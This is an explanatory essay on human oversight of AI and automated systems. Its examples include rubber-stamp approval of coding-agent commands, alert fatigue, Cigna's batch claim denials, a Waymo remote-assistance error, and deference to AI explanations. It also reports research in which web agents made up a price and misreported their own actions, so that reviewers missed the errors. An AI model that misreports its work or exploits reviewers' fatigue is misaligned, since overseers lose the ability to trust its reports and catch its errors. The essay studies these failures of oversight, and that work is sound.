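Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and several features of the test may have understated how well people review commands. The testers were not risking their own files. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may already have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands. Still, careful reviewers would have caught far more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

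Approving everything can look reasonable to a user. If one command in a thousand is dangerous and a real check takes 20 seconds, a developer who checks every command and misses nothing will spend about five and a half hours for each dangerous one found. Refusing also has a drawback. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, but the agent kept trying other approaches. The paper concludes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the user trusts the agent more.

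Some users turn permission requests off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and attributed 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 of the 105, the request showed a command but did not make clear how it would affect the files, a problem that more review time alone would not have fixed.

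Users who turn off approval requests may still be supervising the agent. New Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users do so more often. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more. They may have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work. This takes less effort, but they can notice a destructive command too late.

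### Which ignored alerts were worth ignoring?

Hospitals had this problem long before coding agents existed. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and doses, usually by applying fixed rules, and doctors can dismiss the warnings. Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings without reading them after seeing too many useless ones.

A high override rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, because reviewers should dismiss useless warnings. In 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues published an analysis of 157,483 medication alerts shown to doctors treating outpatients, who overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers judged about 53% of a sample of these overrides to be appropriate. This suggests that doctors overrode roughly 28% of all alerts appropriately and 25% inappropriately.

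The totals hide large differences between types of alert:

| Type of alert | Alerts that doctors overrode | Overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug choice in kidney disease | 78% | 12% |

A manager looking only at override rates would have seen the same problem in both rows. Doctors were nearly always right to dismiss the allergy warnings, for example because the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction, but they were usually wrong to dismiss the kidney warnings. They may have learned from the useless allergy alerts to dismiss the useful kidney alerts too, but the figures can't establish that.

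An unjustified override does not always injure the patient. A doctor may ignore a kidney warning and prescribe a dose that the patient happens to tolerate or that a pharmacist corrects. To count harmful overrides, a hospital has to track what happens to the patients as well as judge the decisions.

### Cigna's PxDx claims system

The health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to check whether the procedure on a claim matches a diagnosis for which Cigna covers it. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, from company documents and interviews with former employees, that the system passed mismatched claims to Cigna's doctors, who signed the denials in batches without opening patients' records. They reportedly denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

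Denying 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 20,000 hours at four minutes each, enough to occupy about 80 doctors for the two months. The 1.2 seconds is an average over batches of claims, and if the report is right, doctors did not look at most of those claims individually.

Cigna replied that PxDx is not AI but a simple tool for checking codes on common, low-cost procedures so that doctors get paid faster. It added that the check denies nobody care because it comes after treatment, although a patient can still end up with the bill. Whether PxDx counts as AI doesn't affect how much a person can check in 1.2 seconds. Cigna's argument that the claims are simple is stronger. If a policy plainly excludes a test for a given diagnosis, a doctor who spends four minutes on the same two codes will reach the same answer. But a doctor could add something by opening the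 patient's record and finding a reason for the test.

This also differs from fatigue. The doctors may have been fully alert, and the process as described gave them nothing to be alert to.

A class action filed in California in July 2023 alleges that Cigna used an algorithm, PxDx, to reject hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination that state law requires. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Judge Dale Drozd agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he allowed part of the case to continue in March 2025. He dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, but let the plaintiffs rewrite them.

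By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The case shared witnesses with a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut. The two sides asked the court for a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to request class certification (permission to sue on behalf of other patients), with the final brief due in March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. The documents and testimony may show what the doctors saw and how long they took, but the court had not yet ruled on whether the doctors' review met California's requirement.

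### Amazon's argument against repeated approval

In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argues that companies should stop treating a person's approval as the gold standard for controlling AI agents. He says people repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to an emergency-room nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day, becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms, and eventually misses a real emergency.

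Brandwine prefers to limit what agents can do and to hold the person who deployed an agent responsible for what it does. Being held responsible gives that person a reason to set the agent up carefully, but it doesn't help them notice one bad command in a long session. Brandwine also concedes that Amazon's technical limits are not foolproof.

His argument is an analogy backed by experience, and he gives no measurements. Anthropic's planted commands are better evidence, but they support only the narrower conclusion that people are bad at approving a long stream of small actions. A senior engineer reading one finished change is doing a different job. Amazon itself seems to value that job. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the company added senior-engineer reviews for AI-assisted changes after a series of incidents that internal documents linked partly to such changes.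 Amazon said only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice an agent took from an outdated internal wiki.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also advises customers to use selective review, stopping the agent only for riskier actions. Its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every agent action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals", while sending none leaves the agent without limits.

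### Equal accuracy, unequal workload

Selective review needs a way to pick the cases, and how well it picks them can matter more than small differences in accuracy. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The researchers accepted verdicts above a confidence threshold and assumed a clinician would review the rest. They chose each system's threshold on half the cases, then used the other half to test whether final accuracy would reliably reach 76%.

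| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of cases sent to a clinician | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Review time for 400 outputs at four minutes each | 10.5 hours | 7.9 hours |
| Lowest review success rate that still meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were about equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence was worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect verdict, Sonnet 5's confidence was higher for the correct one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4's about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. Across all 16 systems, how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones was almost unrelated to accuracy.

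Either workload would fit into the 12 hours that the two reviewers in the opening example have, but a stricter target of 85% would not. To reach it, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a clinician, which would take over 24 hours for 400 outputs.

Comparing systems at a single target is rough, as Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge, because some systems use only a few confidence levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five and could not meet the target without review of every case. Qwen 3.7 Plus was as accurate as MiniMax M3 and better at ranking its answers, but 62% of its cases needed review, compared with 34% for MiniMax M3, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target.

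A bigger weakness is that no clinician reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would produce the right answer 90% of the time, regardless of the number of cases. The breast-screening reviewers studied by Sossavi and colleagues corrected 48% of wrong readings and changed 5% of right ones to wrong. At those rates, and if both systems were as accurate on the second half of the cases as on the first, review would produce the right answer in roughly 78% of the cases that GPT-5.4 sent and 70% of those that Sonnet 5 sent. GPT-5.4 would then miss the 76% target and Sonnet 5 would narrowly meet it. These estimates don't allow for reviewers doing worse when they are tired or short of time.

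## How do screens and prompts lead reviewers to the wrong answer?

The wording of a question can steer even a rested and careful reviewer towards a wrong answer, and so can requiring extra typing for only one of two buttons. This may have happened in an incident with a driverless car in Texas, but investigators have not yet established how much the prompt contributed.

### A school bus in Austin

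At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, flashing its red lights and extending two stop arms. The road has no central divider, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes what followed in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

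Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The robotaxi sent its remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, this time in the lane next to the robotaxi. Then an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The robotaxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

The agent's answer was wrong, but the report does not explain why the agent gave it. Several facts that would help are missing:

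- The report does not describe the agent's screen. The agent may have had live video or a single still, from one camera or several, and the picture may have been blurred or late.
- It gives no times for the question and the reply, so it is unclear how long the agent had or whether the screen showed a countdown.
- It does not mention whether the agent could choose a third answer, such as "can't tell".
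- It does not describe the agent's instructions, or whether the agent knew that "No" would let the car move.
- It does not explain what the car would have done without a reply.

The last gap leaves the type of failure unclear. If the car would otherwise have stayed stopped, the reply was in effect a wrong override, because it undid a correct decision to stop. If the car was about to set off anyway, the agent missed a chance to prevent the software's error. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause and warns that its preliminary information may change.

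### A factual question that works as permission to drive

The NTSB has made no finding about the prompt's wording, so any link to the error is a hypothesis. The link is plausible because the prompt combined two questions. An agent could answer "No" because the vehicle was not a school bus or because its signals were off. An agent who recognised the bus but could not make out its lights might also have chosen "No", and had no obvious way to confirm the bus without also answering about the lights.

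The prompt also asked a factual question, but the reply apparently determined what the car did next, which calls for a different standard of certainty. A wrong "Yes" makes a robotaxi wait a little longer, but a wrong "No" can send it past children who are crossing the road. If the second mistake is 1,000 times as bad as the first, the agent should say "No" only when the chance that the signals are on is below about one in 1,000. But people answering a factual question naturally give the likelier answer. An agent who was 80% sure that the signals were off would reply "No", and the car would proceed despite a 20% chance that they were on.

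The traffic may also have misled the agent. Drivers have good reason to pass a bus when its signals are off, so an agent with a poor view of the lights could have taken the passing cars as evidence that they were off. That inference would be wrong if the drivers were breaking the law.

People don't always use a "can't tell" button, so adding one may not be enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked difficult questions that they could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to that advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" replies, even when it appeared on the screen unrequested. Participants with AI were right about a third as often as those without it, and nearly twice as confident.

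Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones led people to decline to answer more often, but still far less often than people without AI. The robotaxi's question, by contrast, did not propose an answer, at least in the wording the NTSB quotes, so an agent answering it might be more willing to admit uncertainty than these participants were.

### The recall and the regulator's second look

By January, Waymo had already tried to fix its cars' behaviour around school buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened a preliminary evaluation of incidents involving school buses on 17 October 2025. On 10 December Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The company said it had finished installing the update by mid-November, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*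 (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. The incident on East Oltorf Street happened about two months after the update was finished.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The regulator said most of the incidents had happened after November 2025. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta had recorded six more.

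Claims Journal reports that the update should have made cars slow down and stay stopped. The robotaxi in Austin did stop, but it moved off after a remote agent replied. Better detection of school buses would not prevent a repeat if the software still puts an agent's "No" ahead of what the car's cameras show. It is not publicly known whether the update changed the prompt or the effect of the reply, or how many of the other incidents involved a remote agent. If most did not, the prompt would be a small part of Waymo's problem.

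### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

Many review screens also let a person accept an output with one click but require a correction or a written reason to reject it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this difference in effort on 2,784 online workers in the United States.

Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a suggested figure, such as a company's emissions for 2020, and the question of whether it was correct. An AI had supposedly extracted these figures, but the researchers had written them. All workers answered "Correct" or "Incorrect", and half also had to enter the right figure whenever they chose "Incorrect". The results cover the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

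Workers who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but made fewer wrong overrides, and were slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%). Accuracy did not differ in a statistical model that adjusted for workers' characteristics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of research on AI risks, mentions only the missed errors when it summarises this experiment, which makes the extra effort sound more harmful than it was.

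The extra work mainly made people less willing to say that something was wrong, a change in what signal detection theory calls response bias. It may also have helped, because someone who has to enter a replacement must look for one and may discover that the original figure was right. This explanation is a guess, but it would account for the fall in wrong overrides.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the organisation's AI is wrong. Accuracy rose even though four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so the wrong-override rate must have fallen by more percentage points than the catch rate did. The same changes would raise accuracy more with an AI that is right 95% of the time. An organisation that fears missed errors much more than wrong overrides might still prefer to make rejection easy. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the outputs and another correct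 the rejected ones, so that nobody creates more work for themselves by finding an error.

The type of error mattered far more than the extra typing:

| What was wrong with the suggestion | Share of workers who noticed |
|---|---|
| A spelling mistake, such as confused digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

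Every screen showed those rules at the bottom, so the low figure in the last row probably has more to do with workers not understanding the rules than with not having them. For one table, workers had to know two methods of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity to see that the suggestion was right, and only 21% accepted it. Workers spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones, which suggests that most errors did not make them look more closely.

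Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers nor starting with three right or three wrong suggestions made a clear difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than enthusiasts because they missed fewer errors, and according to the paper's abstract, these attitudes were the strongest predictor of performance. But more than half of the suggestions in the measured tables were wrong, which favours workers inclined to answer "Incorrect". Sceptics also made more wrong overrides, so they could lose their advantage with a more accurate system.

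### Following the option that the AI favours

Even when two choices take equal effort, the one an AI agent suggests can act like a default, the option that takes effect unless somebody changes it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, to analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible options, and the specialists did not know that a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour.

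Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

None of these choices was a missed error, because both options were reasonable, and accepting a colleague's sensible suggestion is often a good use of time. The result is more troubling for organisations that treat reviewers' written reasons as proof of independent thought, because a reviewer can write a sound justification that came entirely from the system under review.

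### Why explanations can increase deference

Explanations can make reviewers more likely to agree with an AI, although many designers add them so that reviewers can see why the AI reached its answer and reject bad reasoning. Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School and Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington led a field experiment that found this effect at MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, described in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 entries to a health equity competition, using a standard list of criteria.

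Screeners judged entries without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with that recommendation and a written rationale. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of these three conditions. Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry with either kind of AI help than without it.

On subjective criteria, screeners followed the AI's recommendations 12 percentage points more often when they came with a rationale. On factual criteria, the rationale made no significant difference. Experts and volunteers responded similarly.

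A second paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 screening decisions. It found that AI recommendations led to better decisions than screening without AI, with or without rationales, but that the rationales added no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in a later version of the paper only the unexplained recommendations improved decisions, and the rationales led screeners to reject more entries that an independent expert panel thought should advance.

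The change between versions is a reason not to rely heavily on the estimates of decision quality. Those estimates also depend on the panel's judgement, since nobody knows which rejected projects would have succeeded. The finding that rationales increased agreement with the AI is more reliable because it appears in all three accounts.

A language model can write a fluent rationale for a bad recommendation as easily as for a good one. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and gives convincing explanations for 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation should then raise a reviewer's confidence in an answer only from 80% to about 81%. A reviewer who becomes much more confident than that will miss more errors.

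Now suppose each answer cites a line in a document, and the line supports the answer 95% of the time when the answer is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. If the reviewer checks the line and it supports the answer, the chance that the answer is right rises to 95%. If the line doesn't support it, the chance falls to 20%. These invented figures illustrate why an explanation is useful mainly when a reviewer can test it and wrong answers tend to fail the test.

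### When checking an explanation is easier than doing the task

Reviewers also have to think a check is worth the effort. *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. People could check the summary by reading the passage themselves or studying the summary and explanation. Both took about the same effort, and people tended to accept the AI's answer without doing either. According to the article, people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task itself.

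This fits the results at MIT Solve, where screeners could check a factual claim against the application but had nothing equally firm to check a judgement of quality against. Screeners who clicked more on the AI's factual reasons for failing an entry also overrode the AI more often, especially when they had a rationale. Looking more closely may have exposed mistakes, or screeners who already doubted the AI may have gone looking for support. The experiment shows only that rationales caused no extra deference on factual criteria, not that they helped screeners catch errors there.

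Other results are mixed or weak. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes a study by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained its answers in prose and 37.5% when it gave only an estimated probability of being right. However, the differences among the study's four conditions were not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that no form of support works best for every task, and they replaced the paper's original title, "The Persuasion Paradox", with a more cautious one.

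*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that written explanations somewhat increased people's reliance on AI predictions but did not substantially change their accuracy, however persuasive the text was. An experiment with images of skin lesions, reported by DHInsights (2026), suggests that explanations can do more harm than good for primary-care doctors and laypeople. This evidence suggests that written explanations often increase agreement with the AI, but designers should not assume they will improve decisions without testing them on the task in question.

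### Reviewing what an agent did on the web

An AI agent that works through dozens of web pages leaves a record of its steps, which could serve as an explanation that reviewers can check, but its length makes this difficult. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of how people review such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that displays an agent's plan, a description of each action and screenshots of the websites it visits.

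In the first study, participants ran three agent tasks at once and could watch or step in. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and made up an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price.

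Another task was to collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and five of the ten attempts failed. The agent usually overlooked recipes further down a page, which a reviewer could not find by reading the agent's list. Only one of nine attempts to order a pizza failed. In that attempt, the agent logged that it had added three items to the basket, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

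Participants found the full record long and repetitive, so the second study tested three ways to summarise it. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A short text linked its statements to screenshots. A "specification" listed what a correct answer required and which assumptions the agent had made. For each design, participants judged three finished answers, two wrong and one right.

| Summary | Wrong answers that participants caught | Right answers that they accepted | Average time per answer |
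|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each design was tested on different tasks, which could explain some of these differences. Participants' comments still suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. If an agent visits the right website and opens the right directory but misreads one entry, a chart of its steps would look the same as if it had read the entry correctly.

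### Faster and more confident, with as many missed errors

The third study compared the ordinary display with a new one that combined the specification with the full record. The new display marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on a requirement opened the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, half of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. They rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The published averages imply the counts in this table:

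| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after catching an error | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new display, but participants caught 54% of the errors with both displays. The whole improvement came from two right answers that they would otherwise have rejected, which is too few to rule out chance. They found errors about 15% faster with the new display, though this could also be chance. They were also more confident after missing an error, and this is the only difference whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero, though only narrowly.

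With the ordinary display, people were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones. A manager could have found many of the errors by having the low-confidence approvals checked again. With the new display that difference disappeared, so rechecking low-confidence approvals would have been no better than rechecking approvals chosen at random. This pattern comes from only 11 missed errors with each display, so a larger study should test it before anyone relies on it.

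The ticks may explain the misplaced confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the screen showed a green tick. The display helped reviewers find the agent's evidence faster but gave them no independent evidence. Reviewers also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether the text matched a screenshot, and then missed a mistake elsewhere.

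Participants could also browse the web freely with both displays, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit or harm of the new design. Several said they would not go to so much trouble in everyday use, especially for unimportant tasks, so reviewers might catch fewer errors with either display outside the laboratory. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* suggests combining such displays with cognitive forcing but does not test this.

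### Three months of reading a chatbot's conversations

A screen also affects whether people can bear to keep reviewing. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped the course's 159 students with exercises. Besides teaching, each tutor had to read at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and write feedback on how it behaved.

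The tutors found the work repetitive and did not know whether it made any difference. The assistant did not receive their comments as they wrote them, because the lecturer first wanted to judge the quality of the feedback. In week nine the researchers changed the screen and used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions once, mainly so that it would explain less background and give away less in its hints.

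| Change | How the tutors responded |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to read | They valued the control, and the work felt less monotonous |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It created a sense of community |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Welcome, but they wanted them more often |
| A button to save a conversation for later | They made little use of it, partly to bring cases to colleagues |
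| Messages to students | Some used them to respond to particular mistakes, and one wrote feedback meant for the AI |
| One revision of the assistant's instructions | They liked seeing an effect, but wanted it to continue |

The study measured the tutors' experience but did not count how many of the assistant's errors they caught. It covered eight people and only about three weeks with the new screen, so it can suggest which changes are worth testing but can't establish how well they work. It also did not examine a risk of the filter. If tutors choose the conversations that look interesting, they may miss mistakes in the others, and the errors they find will not show how often the assistant goes wrong overall.

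After the changes, seven of the eight tutors rated their sense of mastery higher than before, and the eighth gave the same rating. They still doubted whether their comments mattered. Faas and colleagues argue that better screens cannot solve this unless the organisation acts on reviewers' feedback and lets them see the result.

The tutors also lacked a common standard for how the assistant should behave, which the new screen could not fix. One noticed that they had criticised the assistant for something in one conversation and for the opposite in another. Others said they did not know how it was supposed to behave, and asked for a common standard. A screen could have displayed one beside every conversation, but the teaching team would first have had to agree on it.

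## What happens when reviewers lack clear rules or the authority to act?

Reviewers with plenty of time and a well-designed screen can still fail if their organisation gives them vague instructions, tells them to look for the wrong thing, or leaves the decision to somebody else. Suppose a school has people review messages that software has flagged as threatening. If the instructions say to report "worrying" messages, two reviewers may treat the same message differently. If the instructions say to report only messages that name a victim, the reviewers will agree but miss a threat against the whole school. If the reviewers can only advise a head teacher who never calls the police, better instructions won't change the outcome.

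These three faults need different fixes, but they look alike from outside because each leaves a warning that someone saw without anyone acting on it. All three have come up in the dispute over OpenAI's review of a ChatGPT account whose user later carried out a mass shooting.

### The account OpenAI banned

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

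The company explained that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and that people then reviewed it. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account for a policy violation but did not refer it to the police because the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

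So the reviewers did not dismiss the software's flag. The dispute is about escalation, which means passing a case to someone with more authority or to an outside body such as the police. The ban also failed to keep the user off ChatGPT. She opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning offenders missed. The company found that account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

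### What staff recommended, and who refused

The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the posts. Some saw them as signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, but management decided against it. OpenAI has said that it considered alerting the police, according to Fortune's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026).

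Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April, and people who were present at the shooting filed 30 more complaints on 2 September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team concluded that the chats "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The September complaints add that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that chief executive Sam Altman ratified it. The legal phrase means that the plaintiffs believe this but do not know it first-hand.

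British Columbia's lawsuit, filed on 21 September, also alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, so the lawsuit is not a second source. An amended complaint from the husband of the murdered educational assistant alleges that OpenAI rejected the recommendation twice, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

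OpenAI denies much of this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane (Claims Journal, 2026). Kwon told Bond that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon, and that political and public-relations factors played no part. OpenAI said in a December court filing that Altman was not involved.

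| Question | Press reports and lawsuits | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff want to tell the police? | Some urged it, and the lawsuits say the investigations team recommended it | It considered a referral |
| Who decided? | Management. The September lawsuits name Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval | Neither Lehane nor Altman was involved |
| Why was there no referral? | To protect the company's image, according to the lawsuits | The chats did not meet the threshold |

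In published statements, Kwon rules out one decision-maker but does not name another. Kwon also mostly does not dispute the central factual claim, that some staff wanted to call the police.

No court has tested these allegations, and a hearing on OpenAI's motion to dismiss is set for 11 February 2027. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December a federal judge refused to keep the conversations fully sealed and allowed only narrow redactions. The conversations can show what a reviewer could have read in June 2025, but the court will need internal messages and testimony to learn who made the decision and why.

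### What counted as "credible and imminent"

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, sets out how the process is supposed to work:

1. Automated systems flag an account or conversation.
2. Trained staff read it in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss it, act on a policy violation or ask for a more detailed review.
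3. Cases that suggest serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk using structured criteria.
4. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

OpenAI has described the 2025 escalation threshold, which is part of the last step, in two ways. O'Leary's letter refers to credible and imminent *planning*, while a spokeswoman told the Journal that a referral required a credible and imminent *risk* of serious physical harm. A user who repeatedly describes shooting people but mentions no date, place or weapon might pose a risk without showing any planning. Two reviewers could reach opposite decisions about that user if one looked for planning and the other for risk. The criteria that staff actually used in June 2025 are not public, so the two descriptions may differ only because they were loosely worded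 afterwards.

The word "imminent" causes a further problem. Few people would call an attack about eight months away imminent, so even a reviewer who had known in June that the user would attack a school the following February could have applied the word literally and decided not to refer the case. An imminence requirement makes sense for deciding whether to send officers to a house tonight, but it is less suitable for deciding whether police should know about somebody at all.

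OpenAI has since loosened the criteria. They now allow that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts also help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new protocol OpenAI would refer the account if the company discovered it today.

According to the letter, the company began refining its criteria with outside experts "several months" earlier, which would be before the shooting. That weakens the suspicion that OpenAI changed the rule only because of public anger. If the new criteria were in force before February, someone could have applied them to accounts that OpenAI had already banned, but the letter does not mention any such check. A company that changes a threshold needs to decide whether to review the cases it closed under the old one.

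A checklist that requires a target, a means and a date is easy to apply consistently, but it misses people who keep those details to themselves. A flexible rule can include them, but it relies more on each reviewer's judgement, so decisions may vary more between reviewers. When OpenAI loosened its rule, it may have improved a badly chosen criterion but also made it vaguer.

### More than 200 referrals to the police

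On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, a little more than two a day. It said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not disclose a total for any earlier quarter, the number of conversations the referrals came from, the countries involved, or how many referrals led to an arrest or charge.

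Without an earlier total, nobody outside the company can tell whether the looser criteria increased the number of referrals. Judging the quality of the referrals would also require knowing their outcomes. If police found a real danger in 100 of the 200 cases, the reviewers were choosing well, but if police found a danger in only two of them, most referrals sent police after harmless people. Even a complete list of outcomes would omit the dangerous users whom OpenAI did not refer, so it would not be enough to calculate the catch rate. Those users are usually discovered only if they hurt someone.

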